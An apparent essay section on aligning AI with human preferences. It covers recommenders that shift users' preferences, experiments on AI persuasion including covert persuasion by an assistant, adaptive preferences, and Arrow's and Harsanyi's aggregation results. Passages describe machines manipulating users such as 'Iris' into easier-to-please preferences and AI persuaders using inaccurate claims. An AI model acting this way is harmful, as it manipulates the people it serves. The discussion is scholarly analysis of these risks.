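Looking back doesn't protect Iris, because by then she has the shifted preferences and is glad of the other content. The limit on influence might protect her, since it requires the distance between her preferences and the baseline, summed over time, to stay within a budget B. If her present preferences are 0 and her shifted ones are 1, showing her the other content from the first day puts her at a distance of 1 for nine days, for a total of 9. A budget of 8 would forbid this, but the machine could comply by waiting a day. It would still score 80 by the preferences she has each day, against 50 for leaving her alone.

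Kanwal and Tran also cap the distance at each moment, and any cap below 1 would stop the shift. Their formula measures how far a person is from the baseline, not how fast she got there, although they describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change. A low cap would therefore also prevent a gradual change over ten years that she welcomed at every step.

They do not specify the size of the budget, the measure of distance or the baseline, and say that choosing each involves a moral judgement. For a teaching system, the right baseline may be a human tutor rather than no teaching. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is wrong where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, and the same could be said of preferences that reflect adjustment to deprivation. Their proposal allows more scope for teaching and therapy than ParetoUD does, but it leaves the hardest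 decisions to whoever sets the limits.

### Legitimate influence

If the other content is conspiracy videos, shifting Iris looks like manipulation. If it is piano lessons, which she would hate on the first day but love once they became a habit, many of us would be glad that someone got her started. The numbers are the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own examples and conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to show which influence is acceptable.

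Consent in advance would help in some cases. Iris might dislike the first lesson and still want to become someone who plays. The 2024 model can't represent this directly, because its reward functions score outcomes and actions but not the change from one set of preferences to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring that change too. Iris could then approve of a shift that comes from lessons she asked for, and object to the same shift if it comes from a feed tuned to keep her watching. But people also change for the better in ways they didn't ask for, such as a bigot who loses his prejudice after getting to know his neighbours, though he may not have wanted to.

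It therefore seems better to look at how the change happens. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on work by Nora Ammann, say that a good assistant lets people's values develop through exploration, reflection, deliberate effort or even drift, and doesn't manipulate or restrict them. Institutions already distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influences on people's values, though the line isn't sharp. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools set out to shape children's values, while the rules on informed consent separate a patient's own preferences from those that result from coercion or illness.

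One reasonable test is whether people would still approve of the change if they knew how it came about. The neighbour's friend probably would, but Iris might not if she learned that a program had picked the videos because they made her easier to please. The test isn't decisive, since a thorough enough change could also make her stop caring how it happened.

### How much conversations with AI change people

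Giving people information can be hard to tell from manipulating them, even though it looks like the most legitimate form of influence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a persuader. Some talked to an AI system and others to a person, such as a champion debater or a professional canvasser. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The AI systems persuaded people more than any group of humans did, apparently because they made more factual claims, about 37 in a typical conversation. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who had heard more falsehoods were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

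The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again. Among these people, a single conversation with an AI system had originally shifted agreement by 12.9 points more than the control chat, but the difference was now 1.9 points. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after one month.

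Moral judgements are closer than policy opinions to what a person ultimately wants. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot tried to change how immoral people thought certain acts were. On a nine-point scale, ratings of acts that participants had judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 two weeks later. However, only 47 people completed the study, and the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them. The researchers report checks that ruled this out, but a larger study that also pushed people away from the middle would be more convincing.

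These experiments all put people into a conversation designed to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave 3,160 American voters an AI assistant to use for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, which another group had at the end, moved views by 0.36, about ten times as much. The hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economic topics, the assistant never mentioned basic income to 40% of the group.

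This is good evidence that a company would find it hard to change its users' minds on a chosen subject without their noticing. It is weaker evidence about a machine that maximises engagement or approval. The assistant in the experiment had to move one opinion in one direction and wait for people to raise the subject. A recommender selects what people see, and any shift that makes them easier to satisfy can help it meet its objective.

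## Preferences adapted to bad circumstances

Poverty, discrimination and illness also change what people want. When people stop wanting things they can't have, a larger share of their preferences is satisfied, so a measure of preference satisfaction rises even though their situation is no better.

### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a starving fox can't reach the ripe grapes high on a trellis, so he declares that they are too green and fit only for louts. The social theorist Jon Elster named this process *adaptive preference formation* in *Sour Grapes* (1983). An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to a restricted set of options. In Elster's cases, people devalue something because it is out of reach, without noticing that they are doing so ("behind the back of the agent concerned", as quoted in Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*,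 2011).

Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes against utilitarians who judge a society by how far it satisfies people's wants. On their view, keeping the fox away from the grapes does not make him worse off, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is sure he will never get them, so his preference is a poor reason for giving the grapes to someone else.

Other changes can look the same from outside. Suppose four foxes walk away from the trellis:

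- One has tasted a fallen grape and found it sour, so he has learned something.
- Another knows he can't reach the grapes and sets out to acquire a taste for blackberries. Elster calls this *character planning* and does not object to it.
- Another still longs for the grapes but has stopped jumping. He is resigned, and his preference hasn't changed.
- The last has come to think less of grapes because he can't reach them, and doesn't realise that this is why. Only he has an adaptive preference in Elster's sense.

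La Fontaine's fox also falsely believes that the grapes are sour, and tasting one would correct that belief. An informed-preference theory can therefore disregard his rejection of the grapes. The theory has more trouble with a fox who knows that the grapes are sweet but has stopped wanting them, because he has no false belief to correct.

### The argument from deprivation

Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes his remark that someone who is hungry, homeless and ill can still score highly on happiness or desire-fulfilment after learning to have "realistic" desires and "to take pleasure in small mercies". Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, makes a similar point about women. Her list of central capabilities, the things everyone should be able to do or be, includes many that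 women have historically not wanted for themselves and some that many women still don't pursue. She concludes that some preferences are a bad basis for social policy.

The argument against measuring welfare by preference satisfaction goes as follows:

1. People who live with deprivation often come to want less.
2. If welfare is preference satisfaction, people who get most of the little they want have high welfare.
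3. Some of these people are in fact badly off.
4. So the measure understates the harm that deprivation does to them, and a policy guided by it gives them too little help.

Suppose Nadia and Grace have the same needs, but Nadia lives on £500 a month and Grace on £800. Nadia has always been poor, and £600 a month would pay for everything she wants. Grace lost a good job last year and would need £1,600. Nadia can afford 83% of what she wants, and Grace 50%. A welfare office has £400 a month to give away and helps whoever is less satisfied. Grace gets all of it, which brings her to 75%, still below Nadia's 83%. If Nadia wanted as much as Grace does, she would start at 31%, and the office would give her £350 and Grace £50, leaving them both with £850. So Nadia gets £350 a month less because she wants less.

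An office that maximised the sum of the two percentages would treat Nadia slightly better, because her wants are cheap to satisfy. It would give her £100, which is enough to satisfy them all, and give Grace the other £300.

The most disputed premise is the third. A committed preference theorist can reply that if Nadia really wants nothing more and isn't mistaken about anything, her life is going well, and Grace is the one who needs help. Showing that this reply is wrong requires a standard of welfare other than preferences. So the argument alone can't refute the preference theory, but it shows what anyone who holds the theory must accept.

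Another reply, which gives up less of the theory, is that Nadia may still *prefer* £850 to £500 even though she doesn't long for the extra money. If she does, the ranking version of the theory implies that the money would make her better off, and the office went wrong by counting only the wants she feels. But a ranking doesn't show how much better off she would be, which the office needs to know to divide the budget. Asking how much she would pay for an improvement wouldn't help much, because she has so little money.

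### What is wrong with an adapted preference

Elster argues that adaptive preferences are less autonomous because they form in the wrong way. Colburn objects that Elster never defines autonomy. Elster treats it as whatever remains after removing desires shaped by a faulty process, so he can't use it to explain what makes a process faulty. Being unconscious doesn't make a process faulty, since we don't consciously decide to be hungry or sleepy.

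Colburn's own answer is that adaptation is *covert*, meaning that what explains the preference would no longer explain it if the person knew about it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. People who learned about the frames might still want ice cream, but they would need another reason. Similarly, the fox can't think "I dislike these grapes because I can't reach them" and keep disliking them for that reason alone. In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way.

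Nussbaum focuses mainly on what a preference is for. According to LibreTexts, she counts preferences as adaptive when injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed them so that people don't want items on her list.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* describes a third account, by the philosopher Serene Khader. On her account, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that don't support basic flourishing, and we believe the person might give it up after examining it and living in better conditions. The preference need not have formed unconsciously or irrationally. Khader avoids saying that the bad conditions caused the preference, because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances.

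The accounts lead to different conclusions about the following three people. Rosa lost the use of her legs at twenty, and at thirty-five she says her life is as good as anyone's. A monk has given up property, sex and a career. Leela left school at eleven while her brothers stayed until eighteen, and she thinks this was right.

| Is the preference adaptive? | Elster | Nussbaum | Khader |
|---|---|---|---|
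| Rosa is content with her life | Depends on how she became content | Possibly, if the list includes moving about freely | No, if she has what basic flourishing requires |
| The monk prefers poverty and celibacy | Not if he chose them deliberately | No, provided he is free to live otherwise | No |
| Leela accepts having had less schooling | Only if she lost interest because school was closed to her | Yes | Probably |

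To apply Elster's account, we need to know each person's history. The monk may have renounced marriage after careful thought, or he may have lost interest in it after several women turned him down. Elster opens his chapter with a remark by Serge-Christophe Kolm that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if it didn't depend on an illusion about the grapes.

Leela's case is a more serious problem for Elster. If her family taught her from infancy that school was for boys, she may never have wanted to stay, and so had no preference to downgrade. Yet the argument from deprivation is about people like her. Nussbaum's and Khader's accounts can both cover her case. Nussbaum can also accept the monk's choice, because she wants people to have the capabilities on her list, whether or not they use them.

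Khader's verdicts seem the most plausible of the three, but they depend heavily on the idea of basic flourishing. She keeps it deliberately vague, and expects people from different cultures to agree on it more easily than on a full account of the good life. But even a vague idea of flourishing is an objective standard, which preference theories were supposed to avoid.

### Can adapting be reasonable?

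Bruckner argues that many preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A runner who ruins her knee and comes to love swimming has adapted to her options, but it would be odd to tell her to keep longing to run. La Fontaine ends his version of the fox and the grapes by asking whether the fox didn't do better than to complain. Bruckner separates the good cases from the bad ones by how people appraise their own preferences. The swimmer would presumably stand by her love of swimming even after thinking about how it began.

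A person's appraisal of her own preferences may have adapted too. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman who grew up believing that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she had no such disobedient wants. By her own appraisal, her reluctance is the faulty preference, but it seems more likely that her circumstances have distorted her wish to be obedient. Bruckner's test works well for the swimmer because nobody taught her that she deserved only swimming.

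### Who gets to apply the label

Calling a preference adaptive can be a way of not listening to the person who holds it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes three mistakes that Khader warns against. Outsiders may think a choice shows what someone wants most when she is only making the best of bad options. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a woman risks exposure to HIV because she could lose her income and physical safety if she refused her husband. They may also mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for a lack of flourishing. Khader adds that oppressed people rarely lose all desire for what is good for them. For example, a woman who accepts a smaller share of the food may still want her own savings, and people who hope to help her can start with that desire.

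The concern about adapted preferences also comes up with disability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) reports that disabled people rate their own well-being somewhat below the population average, but not nearly as low as many non-disabled people assume. Saying that they have adapted to misfortune and are worse off than they think assumes that disability is a misfortune, and their testimony is some of the best evidence on that question. Barnes (2009) opposes treating disabled people's preferences in this way in *Disability and adaptive preference*. The issue has practical consequences because some health systems have given disabled lives a lower value when setting priorities.

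In *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, Stramondo (2021) argues that neither of the two common accounts of adaptive preferences, based on autonomy and on well-being, supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their own lives. We would have to examine individual cases. *Disability, rationality, and justice* similarly looks for a balance between treating people's self-assessments as final and ignoring them. Rosa's contentment is good evidence about how her life is going, but it doesn't show that her city has no obligation to provide ramps.

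### Is adaptation the real problem?

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that adaptive preferences are a red herring, because if something is wrong with such a preference, the reason can't be that it is adaptive. Suppose Leela's neighbour also left school at eleven, but only because lessons bored her, and she has never regretted it. If having little education makes Leela's life worse, it presumably makes her neighbour's life worse too, whatever the origin of their preferences. Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, replies that some adaptive preferences do involve an error in reasoning. This reply applies better to the fox than to Leela, who may have reasoned well from what her family told her.

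Dorsey's point is strong against anyone who thinks that adaptation itself makes a preference bad for someone. It has less force against those who use preferences only as evidence of welfare. They need to know whether people are good judges of what benefits them, and the history of a preference is relevant to that. If Leela would have approved of whatever schooling she got, her approval is weak evidence that she got enough. The neighbour's preference is somewhat better evidence because she could have stayed and tried lessons for longer.

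### Evidence that people adapt

The social scientist Tania Burchardt looked for adapted preferences in the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain that year. According to LibreTexts, she found that the aspirations people expressed depended on their social and economic background. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to continue in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to.

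This is what we would expect if deprivation lowers people's aspirations, but there are other possible explanations. A teenager from a poor family may want to stay at school as much as anyone and leave because the family needs another wage. Concluding that the teenager preferred to leave would be the first mistake Khader describes, reading a lack of options as a preference. Burchardt tried to avoid it by looking at teenagers who could have stayed, so her result depends on how well she identified them. She concluded that a systematic link like this between disadvantage and choice is unjust, which seems right whether or not the teenagers' preferences had adapted.

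*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a study of people near the end of life in which illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported well-being. Some of them may have adapted to poor health, but much of the other 80% could reflect money, companionship, temperament or differences in how people answer questions about well-being. To separate adaptation from these, researchers would need to follow the same people as their options shrink and check whether they then want less. David Clark, who reviewed the evidence from poor countries, concluded that it "only provides limited support for the adaptation argument". Adaptation seems to be real, but it would be a mistake to assume it whenever a poor person says they are content.

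### Machines that learn from people who expect little

Gabriel gives adapted preferences as one reason not to align AI systems with revealed preferences. People who have had few opportunities may want less because they wrongly believe they are not entitled to hope for more. A system that learns from their behaviour would act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

Suppose Nadia asks an AI assistant to find her a cheap second-hand heater. It finds one, and she gives the answer five stars. She also qualifies for a grant that would let her move out of her damp flat, but she has never looked into grants because she assumes they are for other people. A developer who trains on ratings from users like Nadia will get an assistant that is very good at meeting requests like hers. The developer can learn from the ratings which answers pleased her, but not why she expected so little. Gabriel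 adds that taking account of expressed intentions as well doesn't solve the problem, and it wouldn't here, because Nadia does intend to buy a heater.

People also adapt to bad technology. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes an experiment in which researchers compared a search system with versions they had deliberately made worse. Users of the worse versions succeeded just as often because they compensated for the system's weaknesses. They may have changed only their behaviour, not their preferences, but a company that looked only at success rates would have concluded that the worse systems were just as good.

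Whether asking people directly helps depends on the question. If the assistant asks Nadia how satisfied she is, she will say "very satisfied". Comparing her answer with Grace's may also mislead. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* warns that different groups interpret questions and rating scales differently, so similar answers can reflect different experiences. Some users also have no strong preferences, and others lack the words to express theirs accurately.

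It would be more useful to ask Nadia whether she would rather have a heater or help applying for a grant to move. She would learn from the question that an option she had ruled out may be open to her, and she could then rank it. This works because her low expectations depend partly on a false belief about who can get grants. A similar question would probably do less for Leela, who knows that girls can stay at school until eighteen and still thinks they shouldn't.

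For people like Leela, Khader recommends deliberation, in which development workers and the people they hope to help discuss what a flourishing life would involve and decide together what to change. An AI assistant could have such conversations with far more people than development workers can. But it would then be trying to change what Leela wants, and might change it for the worse. A rule against influencing people's preferences would prevent this, but it would also stop the assistant from helping Leela reconsider her view of schooling.

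## Comparing and adding up the preferences of different people

A machine that serves several people has to decide what to do when they want different things. Their choices are only limited help because, as Robbins argued, they show how each person ranks the options, but not whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss.

People make such comparisons all the time in everyday life. For example, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that one person's discomfort in a mask plainly matters less than another person's severe illness. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng argues that economists can't discuss equality or distribution without comparing people. Ng defends these comparisons partly with an idea from the economist Francis Edgeworth, which is to treat the smallest increase in happiness that someone can notice as a unit and count how many units each person gains.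 But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that, on this measure, a more sensitive person gains more welfare from the same rise in income, which not everyone will accept.

### Arrow's theorem

One way to avoid comparing people is to use only their rankings, as in a vote. Suppose a town can build a park, a library or a pool. Ana ranks them in that order. Ben prefers the library, then the pool, then the park. Cara prefers the pool, then the park, then the library. Two of the three prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the park. The majority's preferences form a loop, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

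The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn the rankings of two or more people into a single ranking of three or more options, and asked for a rule that meets four conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and always produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- If everyone prefers x to y, it ranks x above y.
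- Its ranking of x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y, and not on how they rank anything else.
- It has no dictator, meaning a person whose every preference becomes the group's preference whatever the others want.

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all four conditions. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), the usual response is to relax the third condition, which allows many different voting methods.

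In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that we can also avoid the problem by replacing the rankings with cardinal utilities, but only if we can compare different people's scales. Suppose the numbers below are on a common scale.

| | Park | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Cara | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Lowest | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Comparing welfare between people removes the loop. If we can compare the sizes of people's gains and losses, we can add them up and choose the park. If we can instead compare how well off people are, we can choose the library because it is best for whoever does worst.

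Without a common scale, the totals mean nothing. Multiplying all of Ben's numbers by ten changes none of his choices, even between gambles, but it raises the library's total to 37 and the park's only to 24. A machine that infers utilities from behaviour has this problem, since behaviour doesn't determine the scale. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) therefore favours rules whose results don't change when someone's utilities are rescaled, and adapts voting rules to choose between a machine's possible policies. Such rules avoid a comparison that the data can't support, but they ignore how much more Ana cares about the park than Ben cares about the library.

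### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published a more encouraging result in 1955. It concerns rankings of lotteries, and it has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so a utility function represents them.
2. The overall ranking, which says which lotteries are better for the group, meets the same conditions.
3. If everyone ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the overall ranking. If someone also strictly prefers it, the overall ranking puts it strictly higher.

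Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking must then maximise the expected value of a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here Uᵢ is person i's utility, and wᵢ is a positive weight that stays the same for every outcome. The theorem doesn't contradict Arrow's, because it concerns one given set of individual preferences, not a rule that must cover every possible set.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a simple proof, which we can adapt to Dana and her flatmate Eli. As before, Dana gives a week by the sea a utility of 1, a week in a city 0.7 and a week at home 0. Eli gives them 1, 0.4 and 0. Let the overall value of both staying at home be 0. To find the overall value of sending both to the city:

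1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads sends both to the city and tails keeps both at home. In the other, heads sends only Dana and tails sends only Eli. Either way, each of them has a 50% chance of the city and a 50% chance of home, so both are indifferent. By the third premise, the two tosses are equally good overall.
2. By the second premise, the value of each toss is the average of the values of its outcomes. Half the value of sending both must therefore equal half the value of sending only Dana plus half the value of sending only Eli. So sending both is worth the sum of the other two.
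3. Dana is indifferent between the city and a 70% chance of the sea, and Eli doesn't mind which she gets if he stays at home. So sending only Dana to the city is worth 0.7 times as much as sending only her to the sea. Call the value of sending only her to the sea w₁.
4. By the same reasoning, sending only Eli to the city is worth 0.4w₂. Sending both is therefore worth 0.7w₁ + 0.4w₂.

The proof assumes that any outcome for Dana can go with any outcome for Eli, which Harsanyi didn't state until 1992.

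Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that alignment researchers usually cite this theorem when they give a technical argument for aiming at everyone's combined preferences. The theorem appeals to them because many already expect a capable machine to maximise expected utility, which is the second premise, and the third premise only stops the machine from choosing something that everyone likes less. If people's own preferences also meet the conditions, the machine's objective has to be a weighted sum of their utilities. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post on coherent extrapolated volition, concludes that anyone who wants to add a separate term for equality should give up that term rather than the axioms.

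Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will reject the third premise. With the first coin toss, Dana and Eli end up with the same holiday however the coin lands, while with the second, one of them always does better than the other. An egalitarian will therefore prefer the first toss, even though neither Dana nor Eli does. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that this is a principled reason to reject the premise.

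### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Dana's 0.7 for the city may partly reflect her caution about gambles. Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that Harsanyi had only shown how to add up utilities of this kind, whereas utilitarians want to add up welfare.

Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. In one outcome, two people each have a welfare of 5. In another, one has 10 and the other 0. Total welfare is 10 in both cases, so a utilitarian is indifferent. But the utilities add up to 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one, so Harsanyi's formula favours equality. People with this utility function are also cautious about their own welfare, since they prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 10 or 0. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that, under the theorem, the more cautious people are about risks to their own welfare, the more priority the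 sum gives to those who are worse off. This makes the forum post's conclusion less drastic, because a sum of utilities can favour equality without a separate term for it.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether welfare has a scale of its own for his utilities to match. Someone who says that one box is twice the size of another might mean twice the height or twice the volume. Similarly, Greaves argues, the word "well-being" did not specify how to measure differences in well-being before decision theory offered a way. On this view, Harsanyi was entitled to adopt that way, and Sen's objection is mostly about words.

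A machine that serves people's actual preferences has trouble adding them up fairly, because people differ in how they feel about risk. Suppose Dana is averse to risk and her utility is the square root of her welfare, while Eli is neutral about risk and his utility equals his welfare. The machine adds up their utilities, giving each person a fixed weight. A fair rule presumably shouldn't care which of them has the larger share of welfare. If the shares are 4 and 1, Dana's weight must be three times Eli's, so that either arrangement scores 7. But if the shares are 9 and 1, those weights give a score of 10 when Dana has the 9 and 12 when Eli has it, so no fixed weights treat them alike in both cases. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude more generally that if it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, Harsanyi's premises require everyone to have the same attitude to risk. A philosopher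 can reply that there is one correct attitude and that Dana or Eli is mistaken, but that reply doesn't help a machine that takes their preferences as it finds them.

### Fair lotteries

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) illustrates his point with a hospital that has one kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. If each patient has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it, and both are weighted equally, giving the kidney to the first patient on the list is worth 1. Tossing a coin for it is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. The formula therefore values the two options equally, though many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance.

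John Broome replied that we should describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair draw differs from never having had a chance, and if we count unfair treatment as a harm to the second patient, the coin toss is better. As with Sen's guest and the last apple, someone then has to decide which differences matter. Bradley and Stefánsson also doubt that every way of redescribing the outcomes avoids contradictions. They explore the possibility that a half chance of a kidney is worth more to a patient than half the utility of a kidney. If each patient values the half chance at 0.6, the coin toss is worth 1.2 in total. But this gives up the first premise, expected utility for individuals.

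If a hospital kept the formula and tossed a coin only to break ties, the second patient would have no chance of getting the kidney if the first stood to gain just 1% more from it.

### People who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows what happens when their probabilities differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

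If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose it instead gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. A robot with fixed weights can't carry it out. With equal weights, for example, it always splits the cake, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole is worth 30.

Critch and Russell prove that a plan is Pareto efficient by the owners' own beliefs only if the robot multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner had given to what the robot observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become proportional to 0.9 and 0.1, the probabilities they had given to red. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, and splitting it scores 20. After three independent observations like this, Alice's weight is 729 times Bob's, and the robot works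 almost entirely for her.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) hopes that results like this will help countries share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build rival ones, because each side would expect to do well from sharing. The proof assumes that both sides know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch notes that in practice they might misreport what they believe or want to get a better deal.

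The more serious worry is that Alice and Bob can't both be right. If the cake is equally likely to be red or green, the bet gives each of them 15 on average, and they would both have done better to split the cake. They agree on the bet only because at least one of them is badly mistaken. Greaves reports a related objection from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who argue that people have authority over their own tastes but their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference.

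The robot could instead apply its own probabilities to everyone. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) treats this as a justifiable way to work out what people would ideally prefer. The weights stay fixed and the robot splits the cake, even though both its owners asked it not to. This is probably better for them if the robot's probabilities are more accurate than theirs, but the robot no longer follows their actual preferences.

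### Where the weights come from

Critch points out that a machine that serves one person and ignores the other is also Pareto efficient. Harsanyi's theorem comes close to allowing this, since it requires only that each person's weight be positive. For example, a sum that counts Dana a million times as much as Eli meets all three premises.

Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He considered someone choosing between two societies without knowing who they will be, with an equal chance of being each person and having that person's tastes. If they maximise expected utility, they will choose the society with the higher average utility. In a passage quoted in *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi held that this needs no further ethical postulates. John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment but held that people behind this "veil of ignorance" should choose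 the society in which the worst-off do best.

Even if Harsanyi is right about how to choose, we still have to compare people. To work out the average, we have to judge whether being Dana in the city, with Dana's tastes, is better than being Eli by the sea, with Eli's tastes. Equal weights mean something only once someone has put Dana's and Eli's utilities on a common scale.

A simple way to combine people's preferences is to score each person's best option 1 and their worst 0, then add up the scores. Suppose Dana and Eli are sharing a curry, which can be made with or without cashews. Dana has a severe nut allergy, and Eli slightly prefers cashews. The curry with cashews scores 0 for Dana and 1 for Eli, and the plain curry scores the reverse, so an AI using this method would rate the two equally. To avoid this, it would need the information that an allergic reaction is worse than a slightly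 dull curry, which the two rankings don't contain.

### Which preferences count

A plain sum also includes preferences that many people think should have no weight. Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences because he thought that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another. We can accept this exclusion even if we think spiteful people are better off when they get their way, because it only means that their gain shouldn't count.

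To apply it, though, a machine has to know why people want what they want. A woman who wants her attacker in prison may want revenge, protection for others, or both. Even if the machine could read her motives perfectly, it would still have to judge which of them are bad.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion. He distinguished *personal* preferences, about what one has or does, from *external* preferences, about what other people should have or do. Suppose a town can afford a pool or a theatre, but not both. Forty residents would use the pool, fifty would use the theatre, and twenty would use neither but admire athletes and want them to have a pool. The pool wins 60 to 50. Dworkin objected that this counts the swimmers' interests twice, once through their own preferences and again through those of their admirers. If we leave out external preferences, the theatre wins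 50 to 40.

But this rule also excludes a parent's wish that her child recover and a voter's wish that disabled neighbours have ramps. It requires separating one's own affairs from other people's, which is hard to do in a parent's case. The purpose of the sum also matters, as in a case that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe. Most users might say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. We can reasonably add up their answers to learn what users would enjoy, but not to decide what the model should do, because the writers of those stories have a claim too.

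### The liberal paradox

Sen showed in 1970 that preferences about other people's lives can make even unanimous agreement a problem. In his example, at most one of two people can read a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The first, a prude, would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, because he thinks it would do the prude good. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody reads it.

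Suppose that each of them should decide what he himself reads:

- The prude would rather have nobody read the book than read it himself, so nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it.
- The neighbour would rather read it than have nobody read it, so the neighbour reading it is better than nobody reading it.
- Both would rather have the prude read it than the neighbour, so the prude reading it is better than the neighbour reading it.

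These three judgements form a loop, so whichever outcome we choose, another is better. Sen concluded that no rule can always respect both unanimous preferences and even minimal personal freedom.

Harsanyi's third premise requires his formula to respect unanimous preferences, so it can't also guarantee each man the freedom to choose what he reads. Whatever the weights, the sum ranks the prude reading the book above the neighbour reading it. A machine that maximises the sum will therefore either make the prude read the book against his wishes or keep it from the neighbour, who wants to read it. Some people reply that the two could make a deal in which the prude agrees to read the book. That might be acceptable if both freely agreed, but a machine that acted on their preferences without waiting for a deal would skip the agreement that makes the outcome acceptable. We could also ignore each man's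 preferences about what the other reads, but we would first have to judge that reading is a private matter.

### Expensive tastes

In another of Dworkin's examples, a man named Louis deliberately develops a taste for rare wine and plovers' eggs. Suppose he now needs £10 to get as much welfare as Dana gets from £1, and a machine has £110 to divide between them. If the machine equalises their welfare, it gives Louis £100 and Dana £10. This seems unfair to Dana, who gets less money because of a taste that Louis chose to develop. If the machine maximises their total welfare, it gives Dana all of the money.

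Suppose instead that Louis has ordinary tastes but needs an expensive medicine to get the same relief that Dana gets from a cheap one. The numbers are the same as before, so a machine given only the numbers has to treat him the same way. But most people would say that the sick Louis has a strong claim to help and the connoisseur doesn't, because people are responsible for tastes they chose or because health matters more than wine. Both reasons are moral judgements about the preferences, and we can't infer them from how strong the preferences are.

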